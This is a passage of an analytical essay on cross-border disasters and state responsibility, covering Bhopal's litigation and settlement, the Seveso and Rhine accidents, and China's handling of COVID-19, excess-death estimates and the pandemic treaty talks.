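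These results rest on very few cases. Only 17 of the 7,031 men in the health survey reported cancer, and only 46 of the 13,369 in the employment survey reported a work disability. When the researchers tried another statistical model, which they consider less suitable, the estimate was compatible with a large increase in cancer or with none. The effect on schooling disappeared when they looked only at people living much closer than 75 km, who should have had the heaviest exposure. The birth figures are also odd, since boys normally make up about 51% of births. The survey covered women under 50, so anyone in it who gave birth in 1985 was about 20 or younger at the time. The study gives reason to follow up the survivors' children, but it is weak evidence that the gas did lasting damage 100 km away.

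### Why the case is an awkward fit

If India was the state of origin, as the International Law Commission's definition suggests, the origin share of the deaths was 100%; if the United States was, because an American company controlled the plant, the share was zero. The gas could not have killed anyone outside India, since it spread only about 7 km from the plant and the nearest foreign border is hundreds of kilometres away. Bhopal is therefore more useful as an example of what happens when the company with the most money and technical knowledge is in a different country from the victims.

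The main factual dispute in the lawsuits was how far Union Carbide, the American parent, controlled the plant. Union Carbide had supplied the basic process design under a 1973 agreement, trained 40 of the Indian company's employees at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, and sent staff to inspect safety at Bhopal three times between 1979 and 1982. After the last inspection, the inspectors reported "major" concerns. Edward Munoz, a former managing director of the Indian company, swore that the parent had decided to store methyl isocyanate in large quantities despite his warning that only small amounts were safe.

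The company answered that its design was only a starting point. One of its witnesses said that the detailed engineering, which a Bombay firm did under the Indian company's supervision, made up about 80% of the design work. No American had worked at the plant since 1982. The same witness denied Munoz's account, and Keenan left the matter for a later trial, which never took place.

India shared responsibility for the disaster. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, a 2005 review, the government had asked Union Carbide to build the plant, insisted on local shareholders and held 22% of the subsidiary. The site was zoned for light industry and commerce. Officials approved imported equipment, restricted the use of foreign consultants and issued enough licences to fill a five-page list. Officials also investigated after a leak killed a worker in 1981 and after another accident in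 February 1982, but the plant kept running. The Indian government was therefore both an investor in the plant and its regulator before the disaster, and it represented the victims afterwards.

### Which country's courts?

Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, flew to India within days with a technical team. The authorities put him under house arrest, and the government then urged him to leave the country within 24 hours. He went home and never returned for trial.

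American lawyers travelled to Bhopal and filed the first lawsuit in West Virginia on 7 December, four days after the leak. Lawyers eventually brought 145 cases on behalf of about 200,000 people. In March 1985 the Indian parliament passed the Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster (Processing of Claims) Act, which made the central government the only legal representative of every victim. The law spared poor families the cost of suing a multinational on their own. But it let the government settle their claims without asking them, even though the government was a shareholder in the company that ran the plant.

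India sued in New York, where juries awarded more and the parent company, Union Carbide, had its assets. Union Carbide asked the court to dismiss the case under forum non conveniens, a doctrine that allows a judge to decline a case that a court elsewhere could hear more conveniently. India's lawyers argued that India's own courts were too slow and inexperienced for such a case, while the American company praised those courts.

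Keenan sided with the company in 1986. Almost all the witnesses and records were in India, including 193 plant employees investigators would need to interview, and the New York court could not compel most of them to testify. Indian agencies had licensed and inspected the plant, and Keenan wrote that it would be "sadly paternalistic" for an American court to judge their standards. He added that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism".

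Church and citizens' groups had urged the court to keep the case because American companies might otherwise apply lower safety standards abroad than at home. Keenan acknowledged the danger of a double standard but thought the American interest in deterring it was small compared with India's interest in judging its own disaster. The argument about witnesses was strong, but the one about deterrence was weaker, because a company has less reason to spend money on safety at a foreign plant if victims there cannot reach its assets at home.

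The judge tried to address that problem with three conditions. Union Carbide had to accept the authority of the Indian courts, pay whatever they finally ordered if the proceedings were fair, and hand over evidence under the broad American rules. In January 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal but struck out the second and third conditions. The Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987) explains that the judges thought New York law already allowed most foreign judgments to be enforced and that it was unfair for only one side to have wider access to evidence. By then India wanted to proceed in its own courts and opposed a $350 million settlement that the victims' American lawyers had been negotiating. In *Bhopal in the Federal Courts* (2020), Krishnan regards the American litigation as a failure of justice for the victims.

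### The settlement of 1989

India then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In December 1987 the district judge ordered Union Carbide to pay 3.5 billion rupees (about $270 million) while the case continued. The state's High Court cut this to 2.5 billion rupees in April 1988, and both sides appealed to the Supreme Court. In February 1989 they settled for $470 million, about a seventh of the original claim. The settlement was to end all civil and criminal proceedings, and the company paid on time.

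The Supreme Court of India said it approved the settlement mainly because thousands of destitute survivors needed money quickly and a larger award might have been impossible to collect. Union Carbide's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, so India would have had to ask American courts to enforce anything above that. Indian law had recently adopted absolute liability, under which a hazardous business must pay for an accident whatever its cause. American law allowed more defences, and Union Carbide could have argued that an award based on absolute liability violated its right to due process. The threat of another fight in American courts therefore helped keep the settlement low, even though the case had been sent to India.

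The settlement was based on an assumed 3,000 deaths, 30,000 permanent disabilities and about 50,000 minor injuries. By 2022 the government had recognised 5,479 deaths, about 5,000 permanent disabilities and almost 528,000 minor injuries. The disability figure may be lower partly because officials changed how they classified cases. Divided evenly among all the recognised deaths and injuries, the $470 million settlement comes to about $820 each, before interest.

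Survivors' groups challenged the deal several times, and the government opposed them. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the payment but revived the criminal cases, and held that the Indian state should make up any shortfall in compensation. In 2010 the government changed course and asked the court to make Union Carbide's successors pay more, without reopening the settlement. The court refused in March 2023. According to *India*, a report by the German broadcaster DW, the judges said only fraud could justify setting a settlement aside, and criticised the government for waiting so long. Any further help for victims now has to come from Indian taxpayers unless some other claim succeeds.

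### The chairman and the criminal case

Indian investigators charged Anderson, Union Carbide and ten other defendants in December 1987. In May 1988, after several summonses, a company spokesman replied that Union Carbide was an American corporation and "not subject to India's jurisdiction", according to *A Timeline of the Criminal Case Outstanding Against Union Carbide*, published by campaigners for the survivors. Two years earlier, the company had avoided a trial in New York by agreeing that Indian courts could hear the civil claims.

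A Bhopal court declared Anderson a fugitive in 1992. In 1996 the Supreme Court of India found too little evidence for the more serious charges and left only the charge of causing death by negligence, according to a case summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law. In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted seven Indian former employees of that offence, sentenced each to two years in prison and fined them about $2,000. All seven were soon out on bail.

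India did not formally request Anderson's extradition until May 2003, more than eighteen years after the leak. India's Ministry of External Affairs told parliament that Washington refused in June 2004 because the request did not meet the terms of the extradition treaty. India renewed the request several times, but officials told The Hindu in 2010 that they had stopped after 2008 because investigators could not supply the further evidence Washington wanted. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, supported this explanation. Witnesses had said that Union Carbide's executives knew of design faults, but India had not yet proved it to a standard an American court would accept. India sent a second formal request in April 2011, and The Hindu later reported that Washington had still not agreed. Anderson died in 2014, aged 92.

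The United States protected Anderson, its citizen, but India also weakened the case against him. India let him leave in 1984, agreed to drop the charges in 1989, and waited more than a decade after they were revived to request his extradition.

### The site, forty years on

Union Carbide sold its share of the Indian company in 1994, and the state government took control of the land in 1998. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001. Residents sued in the United States over polluted soil and water, but the courts there dismissed their claims.

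In January 2025 contractors finally took 337 tonnes of stored toxic waste to an incinerator at Pithampur, elsewhere in Madhya Pradesh. By the middle of the year they had burned it, along with some contaminated soil and packaging. About 900 tonnes of ash remained, because they had mixed in lime and other materials. The state planned to bury the ash beside the incinerator, near a village of about 20,000 people, until the High Court told it to find another site, according to The Week's *900 tonnes of toxic ash post-incineration of Union Carbide waste causes unease* (2025).

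By March 2026, the ash from burning Union Carbide's waste was in the Pithampur landfill. Campaigners feared that mercury would leak from it into the groundwater. In *Bhopal Gas Peedith Sangharsh Sahyog Samiti v. Union of India* (2026), the Supreme Court of India declined to intervene and sent the complaint back to the High Court. An official report from 2025 had found no mercury in the ash. The Open University's *Bhopal 2025* quotes campaigners who cited a chemist's estimate that burning ten tonnes of the waste released between 1.5 and 6.9 kg of mercury. The High Court has since ordered the state to disclose all its reports on the ash, according to the Free Press Journal's *Jabalpur High Court seeks reports on Union Carbide toxic residue*.

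Survivors' groups say official studies have found contamination beyond the stored waste, across at least 40 square kilometres and in places several hundred feet deep. They told reporters in December 2026 that the state wanted to cover the site with a memorial before anyone had investigated it properly, according to IANS's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors flag groundwater contamination, say concerns being ignored* (2026). They also want the state to take Dow to court. The New Indian Express' *Bhopal gas tragedy* (2026) reports that the state's chief minister called the waste disposal safe and scientific and promised to consult the public about the land.

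### What the United States changed at home

Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia also handled methyl isocyanate, so Americans could imagine the same accident at home. In August 1985 a leak of another chemical there sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act the following year. The act required companies to tell local authorities which hazardous chemicals they kept, report dangerous releases immediately and publish their routine emissions. It also required each district to prepare an emergency plan. In 1990 Congress required companies to plan for the worst accidents and created an independent board to investigate them.

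These laws dealt with several of the failures at Bhopal, where neighbours, police and doctors did not know what the plant contained. But Congress applied them only to plants in the United States, not to those American companies ran abroad, and American courts would neither try the case nor order a clean-up. The home state used what it learned to protect its own residents, as we would expect from its incentives, since no American voter lived near the Indian plant.

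### Seveso and the Rhine

Two European accidents differed in ownership and geography. On 10 July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, a very persistent poison. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. As at Bhopal, the harm fell in the host state and the parent company was abroad. Local officials did not learn about the dioxin for more than a week, and evacuations began after about two weeks. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease, and farmers lost tens of thousands of animals.

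Roche paid for much of the clean-up and compensation. It had more reason to than Union Carbide did, because its headquarters were only a few hours away by road and Italy was part of its main market. In 1982 the European Community adopted what became known as the Seveso Directive. It required operators of dangerous plants to identify their hazards, plan for accidents and report serious ones. Governments had to inform people living nearby and share the same information with other member states that an accident could affect. The rules applied to any plant in the Community, whoever owned it, but they placed no duty on Roche's home state, Switzerland, because it was not a member.

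Unlike the Bhopal disaster, the fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel on 1 November 1986 did much of its damage outside the country where it happened. The company and the warehouse were both Swiss, so Switzerland was both home state and host state. Water from the fire hoses washed roughly 30 tonnes of pesticides and other chemicals into the Rhine, which carried them through France, West Germany and the Netherlands. The chemicals killed fish for hundreds of kilometres, and waterworks downstream had to stop drawing from the river. Switzerland had the jobs and taxes from the plant but bore only part of the damage, and without outside pressure, a state in that position has too little reason to pay for precautions.

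Switzerland's neighbours were rich, dealt with it constantly, and already belonged with it to a commission for protecting the Rhine. Their ministers agreed on an action programme in 1987, less than a year after the Sandoz fire. It aimed to halve discharges of the main pollutants by 1995, make plants along the river safer and bring back salmon by 2000. Sandoz compensated claimants in several countries, and no government sued Switzerland. The European Community amended the Seveso Directive in 1987 and 1988, partly in response to Bhopal and Sandoz, to cover more warehouses. In 1992 Switzerland and other European states signed a wider convention that requires governments to identify plants whose accidents could cross a border, warn the neighbours and prepare with them.

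Three accidents are too few to separate the effect of geography from that of wealth or existing institutions. Still, cooperation came fastest on the Rhine, where the harm crossed borders and the affected governments could press the state responsible. At Seveso, the host state belonged to a community that could write common rules for its members. India belonged to no such community. The 1992 convention would not have covered Bhopal even if India and the United States had joined it, because no gas could have reached another country.

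A different kind of rule would cover what the company does abroad. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to plan against serious harm by their subsidiaries and suppliers anywhere in the world, and victims can sue companies that fail to do so. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The judges thought Zambia was the natural place for the trial, as Keenan had thought of India, but they kept the case because the villagers could not realistically have paid for it there. Such rules give the home state a role in preventing harm that its own residents don't suffer, which could also matter for private AI developers whose systems run abroad. They remain exceptions, and most people hurt by a foreign company's plant still depend on their own government and courts.

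## Did COVID-19 hit China hardest, and how did states behave?

Unlike the gas at Bhopal, a virus does not weaken as it travels. COVID-19 killed far more people outside China than inside it, and China's deaths per head were well below the world average. China did suffer most during two periods of about two months each, at the beginning of 2020 and in the winter of 2022–23, after the government gave up its controls.

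### The toll in three periods

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023. Governments reported only 7 million COVID-19 deaths in that period, according to WHO's *world health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026). Excess deaths include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) explains that the measure also subtracts deaths that restrictions prevented, such as from road accidents and seasonal flu. A country's total can therefore be negative.

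At the end of February 2020, China had 2,838 of the 2,924 deaths that governments had reported to WHO, an origin share of 97%. A month later it had 3,314 of 36,405, or 9%. Italy had overtaken China on 19 March. Wuhan later added 1,290 deaths to its count, but that barely changes these shares.

*Excess mortality in Wuhan city and other parts of China* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared registered deaths in the first three months of 2020 with the number predicted from the previous five years. Mortality in three Wuhan districts was 56% above the prediction, mostly because of pneumonia. Across the city, 5,954 more people died than in 2019. Mortality was normal in the rest of Hubei province and slightly below the prediction in the rest of China, where fewer people died of pneumonia or in traffic accidents.

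Most of these researchers worked for China's own disease control agencies, and registrars in an overwhelmed city may have missed some deaths. Wuhan has about 11 million residents, so the excess comes to roughly 54 deaths per 100,000 people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found about 24,000 excess deaths in New York City between mid-March and early May 2020, or nearly 290 per 100,000. Wuhan's registrars would have had to miss about four of every five excess deaths for the city's true rate to match New York's.

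In 2020 and 2021 the pandemic was overwhelmingly a disaster for countries other than China. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky et al., 2022) puts global excess deaths for those two years at 14.8 million. The table's figures for India and the United States come from that paper, and those for China and Peru come from the same set of WHO estimates, as reported in *Where Death Rates Rose the Most During the Pandemic*. The last row covers China's later wave. The rates are based on each country's population.

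| Country and period | Excess deaths | Per 100,000 people over the period |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2020–21 | −52,000 | −4 |
| United States, 2020–21 | 932,000 | 280 |
| India, 2020–21 | 4.74 million | 340 |
| Peru, 2020–21 | 290,000 | 870 |
| China, winter of 2022–23 | 0.71–1.87 million | 50–130 |

India had the most deaths of any country, but Peru, far from Wuhan, lost a much larger share of its population. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that almost twice as many Peruvians died in 2020 and 2021 as would have been expected without the pandemic. In Oman Observer's *Covid death toll far exceeds reported by countries*, the Peruvian doctor Elmer Huerta blames a shortage of oxygen and beds in hospitals.

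Independent researchers reach similar conclusions. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gives 1.13 million excess deaths in the United States and 4.07 million in India for the same two years. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* (2024) finds that Peru had the world's highest excess death rate in 2020, while the large region that includes China had the lowest over the two years. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025) attributes 3.08 million deaths in India and 1.21 million in the United States to COVID-19 itself from 2020 to 2023.

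None of these numbers is exact. Msemburi and colleagues had death records from only 17 of India's 36 states and territories, and they estimated between 3.3 and 6.5 million excess deaths for the country. The Indian government rejected the estimate. WHO revised its national figures in May 2023, but the data set that holds them, *Global excess deaths associated with COVID-19 (modelled estimates)* (2021), still stops at the end of 2021.

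China's figures are uncertain for a different reason. WHO had only yearly death totals from China's statistics office. About 10 million people die there in a normal year, so an error of 1% in the expected number would create or hide 100,000 deaths, twice the deficit in the table. One Chinese study found almost 1.5 million fewer deaths than expected between January 2020 and November 2022. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (2025) describes another that found more than four million extra deaths by the end of 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the official death totals, which rose by less than half a million between 2020 and 2022. The speed of the later wave is better evidence that China had kept the virus out, because the virus could not have infected so many people so fast if most had already had it.

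China's government lifted its "zero COVID" controls on 7 December 2022. By one estimate, about nine in ten people in mainland China caught the virus within six weeks. Officials confirmed about 81,000 hospital deaths up to the end of January, but the true toll was probably about ten times as high or more. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (2026), a systematic review, found four national estimates of excess deaths, ranging from 713,000 to 1.87 million.

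Researchers could not get official death records for those estimates, so they used substitutes. One team surveyed a national sample about deaths in their families and estimated 1.35 million deaths. Another counted obituaries of university staff and members of an engineering academy, and estimated 917,000 deaths in cities alone. Two teams used searches for death-related words on Baidu, China's main search engine. The review judged all of these studies to be at high risk of bias. It rated two studies of Shanghai's death records much more highly. They found that deaths in one town and one district had risen to more than two and a half times the normal level, but Shanghai is not typical of China. As a rough check, China officially recorded 11.1 million deaths in 2023, about 690,000 more than in 2022. That increase fits the lower estimates better, though it leaves out the deaths of December 2022.

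During this wave China again had more deaths than any other country, and probably more than all the others together. WHO estimates 3.3 million excess deaths worldwide in 2023, an average of about 550,000 every two months. Each estimate for China is higher than that, although the lowest covers three months. The wave was so deadly for reasons unrelated to where the virus came from: few people had immunity from earlier infection, many of the oldest were poorly vaccinated, and the government had not approved foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens.

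Over the whole pandemic, COVID-19 did not follow the pattern of hitting its state of origin hardest. China had roughly 0.7 to 1.9 million excess deaths, between 3% and 8% of the world total, though it has about 18% of the world's people. Its excess deaths per head were less than half the global average even on the highest of the four estimates. The economic damage also fell mostly elsewhere at first. China's economy grew by about 2% in 2020, while the world's shrank by about 3%. China's economic losses grew later, as repeated lockdowns held back growth in 2022.

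### What China did, by date

China's share of the harm from COVID-19 was near 100% in the weeks when other governments were deciding how worried to be. Those governments also depended on China for almost all their information about the outbreak.

On 27 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, told health officials about several patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia. Three days later Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in the same city, warned former classmates in a private online group that patients from a local seafood market had an illness like SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease. City officials sent hospitals two urgent notices that day, and both leaked.

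Wuhan's health commission reported 27 cases in a short statement on 31 December and said there was no clear evidence that the illness spread between people. WHO's office in China found the statement on the commission's website before the government had notified it directly. WHO asked Beijing for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, by which time there were 44 cases.

Meanwhile, the authorities punished people who had given warnings. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they made Li sign a statement admitting that he had made false comments. Li caught the virus and died on 7 February. After an outcry, a government inquiry found the reprimand improper and the police withdrew it. Also on 3 January, the national health commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission,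 and to hand over their samples or destroy them. A Chinese official later confirmed that laboratories had destroyed some samples, citing biosafety.

The virus's genome was the most useful thing China had to share, because other countries needed it to design tests and vaccines. A researcher in Beijing submitted a nearly complete sequence to an American database on 28 December, but the database never published it because the submission lacked technical details. Several state laboratories had sequences in the first days of January. No sequence was public until 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let an Australian colleague post one online. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. They also released their own sequences. Moderna, an American company, settled on its vaccine design on 13 January.

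The delay in confirming that the virus spread between people probably did more harm. From 11 to 15 January, Wuhan reported no new cases. Thailand found the first case outside China on 13 January. The next day, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the national health commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The government did not tell the public this for another six days. On 18 January, a Wuhan neighbourhood held a banquet for tens of thousands of families. On 20 January, Zhong Nanshan, a respected lung specialist leading a government team, finally said on television that people were infecting one another.

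Beijing then closed Wuhan's transport links on 23 January and kept the city locked down for 76 days. The mayor said that five million people had already left, many for the Lunar New Year holiday. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in Nature in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted one week earlier, and 95% fewer if three weeks earlier. Acting three weeks earlier would have meant a lockdown at the start of January, when officials knew of only a few dozen patients, so the 66% figure is a fairer measure of the harm done by the delay.

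The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reviewed these events in 2021. In its interim report that January, the panel found that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully. In its final report in May, it praised Wuhan's doctors for spotting the cluster quickly and criticised the international system for being slow. The panel thought WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020, when its advisers first met, instead of on 30 January. It also noted that existing rules gave WHO little power to investigate, or to publish what it learned, without the consent of the country involved.

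China's government denies concealing the outbreak. In a white paper in April 2025, it said it had informed WHO promptly, shared the genome without delay and given the rest of the world more time through its lockdown. The last claim has some support. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in Science in 2020 that closing Wuhan reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by almost 80% until mid-February. But the first two claims are true only if one leaves out the earlier period when officials silenced doctors and held back sequences.

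### The dispute over the origin

Scientists still do not know how the virus first infected people, but many think it came from an animal sold at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market. Michael Worobey and colleagues showed in 2022 that the earliest known patients lived unusually close to the market, including those with no other connection to it. Swabs from stalls where the virus was present also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the earliest known patients may not have been the first people to fall ill.

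Others suspect an accident at a laboratory. The Wuhan Institute of Virology held one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses. It was also a partner in a 2018 American grant proposal to alter such viruses, but the funder rejected the proposal. No one has shown that the institute held this virus, or a relative close enough to be its source, before the outbreak. American intelligence agencies are divided. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence.

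The question is still open largely because China restricted access to evidence. An international team spent four weeks in China in early 2021 and wrote its report jointly with Chinese scientists. The report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the team had not received the raw data on the first 174 patients. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said all hypotheses remained open, and 14 governments complained about the delays and the missing data. In July 2021 China refused a second phase of the study that would have included an audit of Wuhan's laboratories, and a deputy health minister called the plan arrogant towards science. In early 2023 Chinese researchers put the genetic data from the market swabs online, then withdrew them after foreign scientists noticed raccoon dog DNA in the data.

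In June 2025, WHO's standing advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, the details of animals sold in the markets, or the information about work and safety at the Wuhan laboratories that it had requested. Members disagreed about the conclusions. One resigned, and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report.

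The Chinese white paper, published two months before, said that China had already done its part and that the next stage of the search should take place in the United States. It suggested that the virus might have been circulating there earlier. Little evidence supports this, and the earliest known outbreak was in Wuhan. China is the state of origin under both main theories. One would involve a failure in the government's control of a research laboratory, and the other a failure in its control of the wildlife trade.

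Calling for an inquiry into the pandemic hurt Australia's trade with China. After the Australian government called for an independent international inquiry in April 2020, China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. On 12 May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs, and a week later it put duties of about 80% on barley. It later imposed duties of up to 218% on wine and unofficial barriers to coal, timber and lobster. Beijing said it imposed the duties because of unfair pricing and suspended the meat imports because of labelling faults. It removed the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024, after relations with a new Australian government had improved. Many exporters found other markets, but winemakers struggled to.

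China supported a review of the world's response to the pandemic, which it could accept more easily than an investigation of Wuhan. In May 2020 it joined more than 130 countries in sponsoring the resolution that led to the Independent Panel. The European Union had drafted the resolution without singling China out.

### Aid, travel bans and a lost February

Other governments at first treated the outbreak largely as China's misfortune, and some sent aid. Japan sent masks and protective clothing. EU countries sent more than 30 tonnes of equipment in February. On 7 February the US State Department announced that it had helped deliver almost 18 tons of donated supplies, and it offered up to $100 million to China and other affected countries.

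Some people in government also saw an advantage. On 30 January, when all 170 reported deaths were in China, the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, told Fox Business that the outbreak would "help to accelerate the return of jobs to North America". Ross said this was no occasion for a victory lap, but argued that companies would have another reason to reconsider their Chinese suppliers. He mistook the first weeks of the disaster for the whole of it, and in April American employers cut more than 20 million jobs.

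WHO advised against travel restrictions when it declared the emergency, but many governments imposed them anyway. From 2 February the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of spreading fear. The ban exempted citizens and permanent residents, and tens of thousands of people still arrived from China over the next two months. It also didn't cover travel from Europe, the source of most of New York's early infections. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that even a 90% cut in travel to and from China would have had only a modest effect unless countries also reduced transmission at home.

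Most governments did not act in time. The Independent Panel called February 2020 a "lost month", in which too many governments waited to see what would happen. By the start of the month they knew that the virus spread between people, could overwhelm hospitals and had led China to shut down a city of 11 million. In the United States, the first test kits that federal scientists sent out were faulty, and laboratories had few alternatives until the end of February. Italy discovered on 20 February that the virus had been spreading unnoticed in Lombardy. South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam had the same information from China and acted on it early, with testing, tracing or border controls. All three had very few deaths in 2020.

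China's concealment therefore explains only part of the harm abroad. It deprived other countries of perhaps three weeks of warning in January, and many of them then wasted another four weeks. Because the origin share was 97%, they could easily justify complacency until it was too late.

### Export bans and unequal vaccines

Cooperation weakened once the virus had spread worldwide. China made about half of the world's masks before the pandemic, but in the five weeks from 24 January it also imported two billion. American officials later accused it of hiding the danger so it could stock up. But China needed masks for its own hospitals, and much of this trade took place after 20 January, when the danger was public.

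Rich countries then did the same. Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment on 4 March, and France seized its national stocks. When Italy asked its EU partners for equipment at the end of February, no government offered any. A Chinese aircraft with doctors and supplies landed in Rome on 12 March, and Beijing publicized the contrast. By late April 2020 the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that restricted exports of medical goods. The EU replaced its members' separate bans with a common system of permits, and member states eventually shared supplies and treated one another's patients.

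Vaccines were harder to share because supply was short for most of 2021. WHO and its partners had created COVAX to buy vaccines for all countries together. They hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year but delivered fewer than half. Rich governments had already signed contracts directly with manufacturers, often for several doses per person. COVAX's largest supplier was in India, which stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 when its own epidemic became the worst in the world. At the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three quarters in rich ones.

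Sam Moore and colleagues estimated in Nature Medicine in 2022 that sharing vaccines according to need would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly poorer countries could have used the doses. It suggests that bystander states' choices determined much of where the harm fell, which is one reason the distribution of deaths had so little to do with distance from Wuhan.

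China exported far more vaccine than it imported, and sold most of what it exported. Its vaccines were less effective against Omicron than against earlier variants. Because China chose not to approve foreign alternatives, its own people were less protected when the controls ended.

### Lawsuits

No government has taken China to an international court over the pandemic. The International Court of Justice would have needed China's consent to hear such a case, as it would have needed the Soviet Union's after Chernobyl. Some American states sued China in American courts instead.

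Missouri sued China, its Communist Party and several institutions in April 2020, and Mississippi filed a similar case the next month. American law gives foreign states immunity from most lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity that directly affects the United States. A federal judge dismissed Missouri's case in 2022. In January 2024 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claims that China had caused the pandemic or covered it up, but revived the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment, because buying and selling masks is commercial activity.

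China did not appear at the trial. In March 2025 the judge accepted Missouri's evidence and ordered the defendants to pay about $24.5 billion, three times the estimated loss. The largest award against China concerns masks, and no court has held it liable for the outbreak itself. Missouri's attorney general promised to seize Chinese assets to collect the money. China's foreign ministry said it would never accept the judgment and threatened countermeasures.

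In December 2025 the Wuhan city government and two scientific institutions, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology, sued Missouri and two of its former attorneys general in a Wuhan court. They want about $50 billion and public apologies for damage to their reputations. Each side can win at home but has little prospect of making the other pay. The Bhopal case, by contrast, ended in a settlement, which Union Carbide paid.

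### New rules, and the missing annex

States have been much slower to agree on new rules after COVID-19 than they were after Chernobyl, when two treaties took five months. They first did so on 1 June 2024, when WHO's members amended the 2005 International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks. The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for outbreaks that are spreading or likely to spread widely and need a rapid, coordinated response. Each state must name an authority to put the rules into effect. A new committee will help states comply, and a new financial mechanism is meant to help poorer states pay for compliance.

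The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most states, but not for the United States. Its government had rejected them in July 2025, saying they threatened national sovereignty, and it left WHO in January 2026. The amendments would have made only a limited difference in January 2020, because WHO still cannot send inspectors into a country without permission and states still face no penalty for reporting late.

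The second result was a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. WHO's members adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. China supported it, and the United States took no part. Its parties promise to strengthen surveillance, reduce the risk of diseases passing from animals to people and spread medicine production more widely. The treaty explicitly gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or require vaccination.

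The agreement's central bargain is still unfinished. Under pathogen access and benefit-sharing, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside a fifth of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO to distribute during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries insisted on this because they had struggled to get vaccines in 2021. States must adopt an annex with the details before they can sign the agreement, which takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

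Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex for the May 2026 World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, but missed that date. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged heads of government to help the world "finish what it started". After another round of talks in July, the members agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). In September, one of the agreement's architects warned that delay could endanger the process (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

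The remaining disputes are technical but important. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, and whom an advisory group should report to. They had not settled which pathogens the system would cover or whether to exclude influenza. Delegates from richer and poorer countries said positions were converging and saw no reason to rush.

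*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the annex negotiations in November. She had helped lead the talks on the main agreement. The round that ended on 13 November again produced no final text. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments now aim to have the annex ready for the assembly in May 2027, more than seven years after Wuhan's first patients fell ill.

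## What does the 1918 influenza show about a disaster of unknown origin?

Both main theories about where COVID-19 began point to China, but researchers have traced the 1918 influenza to three different countries. The most widely cited estimate is that it killed about 50 million people, more than twice as many as COVID-19, when the world had a quarter of today's population. Whichever of the three countries it began in, most of the dead lived elsewhere.

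### Kansas, Étaples or China?

The influenza came in waves. In the spring and early summer of 1918 it made many people ill but killed few. The wave that began in late summer caused most of the deaths, and another followed early in 1919. Unlike ordinary influenza, the 1918 disease killed many young adults, and the faces of dying patients often turned a bluish purple as their lungs failed. Nobody isolated a human influenza virus until 1933, so historians searching for earlier cases mostly look for these signs in old medical reports.

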